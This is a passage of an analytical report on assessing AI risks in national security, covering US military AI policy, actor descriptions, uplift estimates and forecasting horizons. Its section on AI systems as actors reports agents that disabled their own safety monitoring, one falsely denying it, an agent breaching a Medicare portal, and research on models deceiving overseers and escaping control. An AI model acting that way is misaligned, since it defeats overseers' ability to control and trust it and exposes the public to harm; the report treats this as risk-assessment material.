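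The government may also move a model from one use to another after buying it. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the dispute that followed with Anthropic, which refused to remove contract terms that prohibit using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. A contract that permits any lawful use doesn't limit the domain. An assessment of the model for logistics would not justify using it for targeting, so the department would need an internal rule requiring a new assessment when the use changes.

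### How the United States sorted its own uses

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, adopted in October 2024, did much of this sorting. It applied to AI in national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military and similar work. It prohibited nine uses and required extra precautions for uses it called high-impact.

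A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, including to national security, safety or civil liberties. The framework listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and working with biological or nuclear materials that could be made into weapons.

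Whether a use was prohibited or high-impact often depended on how much of the decision the AI made. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, but they could use AI that significantly influenced the decision if they took the precautions for high-impact uses. Some of the prohibitions were conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This requirement would probably have covered a warning officer's judgement, but it did not forbid agencies from using AI to analyse the warning data.

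Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to write down its purpose, its expected benefits and the ways it might fail. It also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. These requirements led agencies to assess a particular use, which the sector assessments in the GAO audit had not done. But the framework set no numerical threshold for a "significant" risk, so two agencies could classify similar uses differently. It also left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09.

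The framework is no longer in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance. The framework carried out a requirement of that earlier memorandum, issued under President Biden (White House, 2024).

The new memorandum sets general requirements for AI but does not list prohibited or high-impact uses. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies may not use it for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or secretly change an AI system on which the armed forces depend. An assessor can use these requirements as headings, but they do not distinguish AI used to plan logistics from AI used to help with targeting.

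The memorandum left the details to later documents. It gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems and update directive 3000.09, and 120 days, until October 3, to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risk and submit standard testing methods for review. Both deadlines have passed, but it is unclear which documents are finished, and some may be classified. Until a public replacement appears, an agency that wants to sort uses of AI has to make its own categories. The 2024 lists are still a reasonable model, although they have no authority.

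Observers disagree about the direction of the change. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, criticises the memorandum for providing no framework comparable to the one it withdrew. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as signs that the administration was becoming more cautious. Both readings have some support in the text, which calls for rigorous testing but also for officials to have the most advanced models "without delay". EPIC's point matters more for risk assessment, because a general instruction to test thoroughly does not specify which uses need the most thorough tests.

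Congress may restore some of the detail. A defence bill in the Senate would write parts of directive 3000.09 into law, including a duty to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill requires human judgement without explaining what that would look like. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

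There are also signs that written rules do not reach every project. GAO asked 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of them said no requirement for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the projects included weapons for target recognition. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common the problem is. But Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, so it could hardly review hundreds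 of uses closely.

### Whether general models should meet safety-critical standards

The 2024 framework asked agencies to judge whether benefits outweighed risks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that a general-purpose model in a military system should meet a stricter standard, the kind of numerical safety thresholds that engineers already apply to nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons.

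Khlaaf and West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate risks, but that society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West contend that society has made no comparable decision about AI, and that AI companies have set their own limits instead. In their view, the companies justify looser limits by citing an arms race with China, even though the United States developed its nuclear safety standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

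Khlaaf and West also object to the way AI companies use engineering terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. It has to show that the system meets a threshold somebody else has already set. Khlaaf and West argue that Google DeepMind's safety framework confuses the safety case with the threshold by using safety cases to help set the threshold. An official who sees the term may wrongly assume that the model has passed the test used in engineering.

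Safety integrity levels are one example of such a threshold. They limit how often a protective system may fail when it is needed, from 1–10% of the time at level 1, the least demanding, to 0.001–0.01% at level 4.

Meeting the highest level takes a great deal of evidence. A system that fails with probability *p* on each test has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure, because that is how many it takes for this chance to fall below 5% when *p* is 0.01%. The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. A high score on a few hundred general questions is far too little evidence.

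Khlaaf and West compare general AI tests to trying to certify a "generic" vehicle. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against requirements for its intended use, because no single test could cover every kind of aircraft. By the same reasoning, a model's performance on puzzles is poor evidence that it can safely help choose targets. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They warn that commercial models can bring new weaknesses into military systems, because an attacker might tamper with the model or its data long before the armed forces receive it.

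Supporters of general models can reasonably reply that safety standards of this kind assume a fixed system with a specified use, and a general model has neither. Staff can ask it almost anything, so testers cannot list every situation in advance. Developers also update models frequently. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview performed noticeably better on its cyber tests than an earlier one with the same name, and an update might just as easily make some other behaviour worse. A certificate for one version might therefore be out of date within months. Failure is also difficult to define for some tasks, since an intelligence summary can mislead by what it leaves out even when every sentence is accurate.

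This reply is persuasive against certifying a model for all military purposes, but Khlaaf and West say instead that evaluators have to assess a particular use. Even when the model is general, an armed force can fix the use by limiting the questions staff ask, freezing the version, specifying the data and requiring a check that doesn't depend on the model. Testers then have something definite to examine, but the armed force loses some of the flexibility and speed that made the general model attractive.

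How much flexibility to give up depends on the use. For nuclear warning and targeting, where errors are irreversible and people have little time to catch them, the case for strict thresholds is strong. If nobody can specify such a use well enough to test it, that is a good reason not to use a general model for it. For a logistics plan that staff review over a day, the burden of such standards would probably outweigh the benefit. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends approval requirements that rise with the risk, along with independent review and tests of how people work with the system.

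Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they exclude comparisons with human performance altogether. If exhausted analysts currently misidentify many vehicles, a model that makes fewer mistakes could save lives even if it misses an engineering threshold. The comparison would have to cover the worst errors as well as the average, because a model might make fewer mistakes overall but repeat the same one across a hundred headquarters. Numerical thresholds also work best for failures that occur at random, whereas an enemy will look for an input that makes the model fail every time. An assessment of a targeting model would therefore need both a failure rate and tests by people who are trying to deceive it.

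### Setting the limits of a domain

Suppose a defence ministry is assessing the risks of using a general-purpose model to help analysts find military vehicles in drone images. "Military AI" would be too broad a domain, and even "decision support" would be too broad because it includes systems with little in common.

The assessor should begin by identifying the decision the assessment will inform and who will make it. Here, an official has to decide whether one headquarters may use the model, so the assessment leaves out an enemy's use of similar tools and the ministry's use of the model for logistics. Those uses may pose more serious risks, but this official's decision will not change them.

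The next step is to trace the model's output to the point where it could cause harm. The model marks a vehicle, an analyst confirms it, and a commander orders a strike. If the vehicle was actually a bus, the strike could kill its passengers. The domain should include every step at which the error could get through or someone could stop it. It therefore has to cover the images going into the model and the analyst's working conditions, as well as the model's accuracy.

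The assessor then lists what limits the harm at each step and checks whether the same limits apply throughout the domain. An analyst with live video and ten minutes to decide is better placed to limit harm than one with a single image and thirty seconds. If the headquarters will use the model in both ways, the assessor should assess each use separately, because a single failure rate would not describe either one accurately.

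Finally, the assessor writes down which risks the domain excludes and who is responsible for them. For example, the ministry's cyber staff may already be assessing the risk that an enemy breaks into the network that carries the images. Naming the staff lets the official check that they are doing so. Otherwise, each team may assume that another has covered the risk.

It helps to test the domain's limits on a few specialists before estimating anything. If they describe unrelated events when asked for a typical failure, the domain is probably too wide. Other signs are that they keep answering "it depends which system you mean", that the proposed safeguards would help with only part of the domain, or that no single official could act on the result. The assessor's use of evidence can also show the problem. For example, if the assessor uses good data on recognising tanks to support a claim about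 recognising armed people, the domain contains at least two problems.

A domain can also be too narrow. An assessment of one model version's ability to recognise one type of truck might be precise, but the next software update could make it obsolete. For an adversary's AI, a good test is whether the attacker could leave the domain with little effort. If criminals could switch from one brand of pump controller to another in an afternoon, an assessment of the first brand alone would be falsely reassuring. The assessor should also consider widening the domain if assessments of several neighbouring domains reach the same conclusion or depend on the same model or supplier. In the drone example, ten headquarters might each judge their own risk to be small while using the same model with the same blind spot. Only an assessment that covered all ten would show how many strikes that blind spot could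 affect.

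## Specifying the actor

After choosing a domain, an assessor specifies whose actions could cause the harm. Many documents refer only to "malicious actors", a phrase that covers both a teenager trying out a hacking tool and an intelligence agency with thousands of staff. The phrase roughly describes what these people intend but not what they can do, and a defence that stops the teenager may not even slow the agency down.

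The phrase can also leave out people who matter. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of misuse, describes a hypothetical inexperienced user who, while experimenting with an AI coding tool, unintentionally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. This user has no malicious intent, but the program would be just as dangerous to anyone it reached.

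### What a description should contain

A useful description covers the actor's intent, skill, resources, access to models and tolerance of risk.

An actor's intent largely determines its targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that used Claude to attack computer networks between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a suspected Russian espionage operation, which mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts. Others were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, who stole companies' data and demanded money not to publish it. A drone manufacturer has reason to worry about both, while a retail chain probably needs to prepare only for the criminals.

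An assessor should describe an actor's skill relative to the task. Calling the criminals in the water example "sophisticated" would hide their weakness with industrial controls, which is where AI could help them most.

An actor's resources include people, money, time, equipment and anything it has already built. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND points out that states keep and reuse their hacking tools, so a new attack takes far fewer resources for them than for someone starting from nothing. An assessor who ignored these existing tools might wrongly conclude that no state would find the attack worthwhile.

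Actors differ in which AI models they can use. Anthropic lets only vetted people and organisations use its Mythos 5.1 model directly. Actors can also steal access, as a ShinyHunters affiliate did by taking a victim's key to an AI service and using it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Others can download open-weight models, which they can run and modify without a company checking what they do. The best model an actor can realistically use may therefore be weaker than the best one in existence, but it may also have fewer safeguards.

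Tolerance of risk is how much risk the actor will accept, including the risk of arrest, retaliation or death. The suspected Russian group set up its software so that victims would not notice it reading their WhatsApp messages, while the criminals put stolen data on a public website to increase the pressure to pay. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was assessing states' tolerance of risk, rather than their ability, when it judged that they would probably disrupt water systems only in a crisis or conflict.

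For the water example, the full description might read: *about ten experienced hackers who want a ransom, can break into office networks but do not understand industrial controls, have several months and up to $1 million, use both public and open-weight models, and would avoid an attack likely to provoke a military response.* Some of these details may be wrong, but a specialist can correct them, whereas "malicious actors" is too vague to correct.

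### RAND's five levels of capacity

RAND researchers defined five levels of operational capacity (OC) to give AI companies and policymakers a common way of discussing how well a company protects its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied these levels to protecting the research ideas behind the models.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget | What the attackers start with | Examples |
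|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
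| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

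The levels describe operations rather than organisations, so naming a state does not determine which level applies. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A small water utility can reasonably assume that no state will spend a billion dollars attacking it, but a company developing frontier models may not be able to.

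Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that several attack methods, including the use of exposed passwords, were feasible even at OC1, the lowest level. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

A single scale can't capture every difference between actors. OC3 includes both a criminal gang and a disgruntled employee, because RAND thought that strong protection against either would take a similar investment. But the measures only partly overlap, since a better firewall does little to stop someone who already works at the company. The scale also leaves out intent and risk tolerance, so an assessor has to add them.

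RAND designed the OC levels for cyber operations and related spying. A similar scale for biological weapons would need to cover laboratory experience, equipment and access to materials. Even within cyber operations, experts agreed much more about what attackers could do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. An assessor should therefore allow for more uncertainty when estimating what states can do.

### Who gains most from AI

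How much AI helps an actor depends on what the actor could already do. Relative uplift is the ratio of the chance of success with AI to the chance without it, and absolute uplift is the difference between them.

Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 0.1% to 1%, and a state programme's chance from 50% to 75%. The novice's chance becomes ten times as high and the state's only one and a half times as high, but the state gains 25 percentage points and the novice 0.9.

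Novices and states also differ in how much harm they could do. If the novice's weapon would kill 10 people and the state's 100,000, AI adds an average of 0.09 deaths to each novice attempt and 25,000 to each state attempt. AI would have to assist about 280,000 novice attempts to add as many expected deaths as it adds to one state attempt. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a tenfold improvement for novices would not by itself make them the main danger.

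The comparison could still reverse once the assessor considers how likely each actor is to try. A state may build a weapon and never use it because it fears retaliation, while a small group may feel it has little to lose. Ratios are also not useful when an actor had no chance of success without AI, because any chance with AI is then an infinite increase. For such an actor, the assessor should report the absolute probability.

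AI can also lead to more attacks without making any one of them more capable. Gekker and colleagues describe a security expert who uses AI to build a cyber weapon that previously only states could build. They also describe software developers with no security background who use AI to create automated attack tools. The expert's attack is more capable, while the developers' tools mostly make strong attacks more common.

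*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift in a similar way. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is more attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. A gang that makes ten attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect one success a year. It can expect two if AI doubles either the number of attempts or the chance of success. If only the number of attempts rises, existing defences still stop nine out of ten, and the defender's main problem is keeping up with the volume. If the attacks improve, some of those defences no longer work.

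The number of attacks can matter a great deal to a country even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. RAND gives a similar warning about its feasibility scores, which describe a single operation.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the leading AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them. They found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Still, the lack of a pattern is a good reason to estimate uplift separately for each actor, as the NCSC has done for cyber threats to the UK.

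### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology offers unusually direct evidence about one kind of actor, the novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

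The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use as a research tool.

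Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore does not prove that AI gave novices no help.

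Some results suggested that AI did help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

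The upper end of that range is probably the most useful figure for a risk assessment. It suggests that these models very probably did not make this kind of novice ten times more likely to succeed at a typical task.

The trial also gives some idea of what held the novices back. The models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. An assessor should therefore consider both which models an actor can access and how well they can use them.

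The participants in this trial, mostly undergraduates, worked alone after four hours of training in using AI. Their task was easier than a real attacker's in that they did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, but harder in that they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home.

The results do not transfer to trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. They apply even less to states, which can employ teams of scientists. The results are also out of date, because participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the study and developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

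### Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons

AI developers have to judge newer models without waiting for an eight-week trial. Both of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons describe an actor as well as a capability.

The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. As *CB Threat Models* summarises it, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can in effect replace the rare experts that even a well-resourced team would need to develop such a weapon.

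In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors. It also judged that month that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. In July it put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

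Anthropic has kept to this position. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were fairly similar to the actor in CB-1, since about four in five came from scientific or technical fields. The trial's results do not contradict Anthropic's judgements, because the trial used different models from the ones Anthropic assessed. A company may also reasonably apply CB-1 safeguards before anyone has shown that novices succeed in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with a 2026 model would be a good way to find out how much has changed.

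CB-2 is a less complete guide to the risk from states. A state that already employs the rare experts does not need AI to replace them, but AI might still help them work faster or try more designs. Anthropic's comment about Mythos 5 suggests that a model can seriously help such a team while remaining below the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that a revised definition of the threshold considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce expertise, not other ways it might help.

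Anthropic's method for deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 is also open to doubt. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the decision depended mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. These exercises are slow to repeat for every new model, and their results depend on how well the participants can draw out the model's abilities. A defence ministry should read "below CB-2" as a judgement about a well-resourced team that lacks rare experts, and make its own estimate for a state that has them.

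### Whether AI makes actor classes obsolete

If AI can supply skill, classifying attackers by skill may no longer make sense. The best evidence for this objection comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's database of attackers' techniques, and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact.

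The share of actors with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. More low- and mid-skill actors were also using AI to work inside networks they had already broken into, which used to require expertise.

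By September, Anthropic had concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". For example, a politically motivated hacker had used stolen keys to AI services to keep up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic believed such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

These findings have limits. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their score measures how concerning an actor's use of AI was, not whether the attack worked, and a person who asks for help with 16 techniques may carry out most of them badly. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. If the most capable attackers prefer other models,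 the data would understate the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers.

Even so, an attacker's skill without AI is becoming a poor guide to what they can do, so the best response is to classify actors by what they can do with it. RAND's levels already allow for this, because they define an operation by the number of people it is comparable to, and RAND specifies that the definition overrides the label. If a lone amateur's AI agents do the work of ten professionals for several months, the amateur is running something close to an OC3 operation. An assessor can record the actor's level with and without AI, and the difference is the uplift.

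AI also leaves other differences between actors in place. It does not give a lone hacker a government's legal protection, control of a telephone network or a spy inside the target company. The suspected Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates both relied heavily on AI, but the Russian group used its access to companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. The affiliates took whatever data they could sell or use for extortion, and one of them carelessly exposed his own server. Intent, resources and tolerance of risk can therefore distinguish actors whose technical abilities look alike.

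Assessors also need to reclassify actors on a schedule, because any marker of danger may stop identifying the dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues suggest checking whether attackers build software that lets a model carry out many stages of an attack with little human input. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 had such software. The campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that anyone could download free tools that reproduced much of that software.

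For cyber operations, a review every six months seems reasonable, with an extra one after a major model release. An annual review would have missed most of the change between the two halves of Guru and colleagues' study as it happened. Each classification should record its date and the model it assumes, so readers can tell when it has expired.

### AI systems as actors

The descriptions so far assume that a person is behind the harm. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that this assumption is a blind spot in defence planning. It also questions the study of threats one at a time. The paper was written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons.

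Generous and colleagues point to research in which models deceived the people overseeing them, changed people's opinions and showed some of the abilities needed to copy themselves. They argue that an AI system that combined such abilities and escaped human control could threaten the United States on the scale of a hostile state. They accept that this may be unlikely in the near term.

The incidents companies disclosed in 2026 were much less dramatic. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime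 minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

None of these three cases comes close to a threat on the scale of a state. But an assessor who considered only people with a motive would probably have missed them all, which is a good practical reason to include AI systems as actors.

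Intent is the hardest part of the description to apply. OpenAI thought the monitoring cases might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for them. An assessor only needs to know what task people gave the agent and what it tends to do when something gets in the way, not whether it wanted anything. The other parts of the description also need some adapting.

| Part of the description | For a group of people | For an AI agent |
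|---|---|---|
| Intent | What they want | The task people gave it, and what it tends to do when something blocks that task |
| Skill | Their training and experience | Its results on relevant tests, using the tools it will have at work |
| Resources | People, money, time and equipment | Computing power, running time and the number of copies |
| Access | The models they can use | The systems and passwords it has, or could obtain |
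| Tolerance of risk | How far they fear arrest, retaliation or death | Whether it stops or asks for approval before an action that could do harm |

Deterrence is also poorly suited to an AI system outside human control. As Generous and colleagues explain, it works only on an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. Such a system might do none of these things, and sanctions or even military force might have little effect if it could copy itself and secure its own computing power. The researchers recommend closer monitoring and teams ready to respond. They also want more secrecy about how people detect misbehaving AI, because developers train new models on public discussions of the subject.

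This argument is persuasive for a system that has escaped, but today's agents still have operators who can be deterred. The threat of fines or lost contracts can push a company to limit what its agents can access and to report incidents promptly. An assessor should therefore name the operator as well as the agent, which also makes it harder for a company to deny responsibility for its software's behaviour.

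For the water utility, such a description might read: *a maintenance agent, run by a contractor, that can change settings on the utility's computers, works overnight without supervision, and in testing sometimes switched off a safeguard that blocked its task.* The utility could act on this description by requiring a person to approve any change to a safeguard and by making the contractor liable for unapproved changes.

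## Setting the time horizon, with UK cyber assessments checked against events

An assessment's time horizon should depend on the decision it informs. The statement about criminals attacking water utilities covered two years. That suits a manager choosing protective measures, but it is too long for a technician deciding what to patch this week and much too short for an engineer designing a submarine.

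### Months, years and decades

An assessor can work out the time horizon from how long a protective measure takes to put in place and how long it must then keep working.

Patching takes days or weeks. By May 2025 the time between a software flaw's disclosure and attackers' first use of it had shrunk to days, according to NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. An assessment for the people who patch should cover the next few months, because a forecast for 2030 would not change which flaw they repair first.

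Procurement takes years. Suppose a utility needs three years to replace its pump controllers and expects to keep the new ones for fifteen. An assessment that looks two years ahead would end before the new controllers were running, so choosing them requires a longer time horizon.

Major weapons programs last decades. In their paper for Los Alamos, Generous and colleagues give the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class ballistic missile submarines. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. The F-35 fighter and the next US land-based nuclear missile have similarly long lives. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take ten years.

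Nobody can give a meaningful probability for what AI will do to submarines in 2080, but the navy still has to choose a design. The assessor can instead ask which assumptions the design depends on and what the consequences would be if one failed. For instance, a missile submarine is useful largely because enemies cannot find it.

### The Los Alamos argument about pace

Defence planners have managed long horizons by estimating how science will progress during a weapon's life. Generous and colleagues describe this as keeping two clocks in step, one for how quickly a country develops its defences and one for how quickly science gives its adversaries new options. They argue that AI will put the clocks out of step because it speeds up science, while submarines still take more than a decade to build.

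They support this by imagining an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who had to predict three scientific advances from the rate of progress at the time. The first was predicting the shapes of proteins. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that rate researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, an AI system that reached near-experimental accuracy within a few years. The second was weather simulation, where an AI model called FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, faster hardware alone would have taken until 2045 to give that speedup. The third was the discovery of nearly 400,000 stable new materials, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier pace of about 2,500 a year.

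Generous and colleagues also compare the costs of human and AI research. A team of six mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each. At those prices, AI would be the cheaper way to find a working idea even if each of its attempts were a million times less likely to succeed. This applies only to problems where checking an answer costs little. Generous and colleagues think that finding new ways to detect undersea vehicles may be one such problem, which could make submarines more vulnerable.

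The argument is a strong warning against extending past trends but a weaker forecast. Its three examples are successes picked in hindsight, from fields with plenty of data or a quick way to check results. An adversary who found a new way to detect submarines would also have to build the sensors and put them in the ocean, which could take years. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, and they wrote that the United States had almost no ability to forecast one.

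They prefer to rely less on any single forecast. Because nobody may be able to modify existing systems quickly enough, they suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race. More generally, an assessor should record how long a system would take to change as well as how long it will last.

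### What the UK's probability terms mean

Cyber threats change quickly enough that readers can check old assessments against events. The NCSC published assessments of AI's effect on the cyber threat in January 2024 and May 2025, and both used a standard set of probability terms. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the UK government's analysts, assigns each term a range of probabilities.

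| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that analysts use words because exact figures would make their judgements look more precise than they are. But readers who don't have the table can misinterpret those words. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people taking a quiz assigned numbers to various phrases, and their answers varied most for "realistic possibility". "Unlikely" may also mislead. Many readers probably take it to mean that they can ignore something, although an event with a 30% chance happens almost one time in three.

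PHIA asks analysts to rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. The rating reflects the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. A reader who saw "unlikely, with low confidence" would know that the judgement could soon change. Neither of the NCSC's published assessments gave a confidence rating, although one would have been particularly useful for AI.

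### The January 2024 assessment

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covered two years. It divided attackers into three classes and attacks into five stages, then graded the uplift AI would give each class at each stage. From lowest to highest, the grades were "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant".

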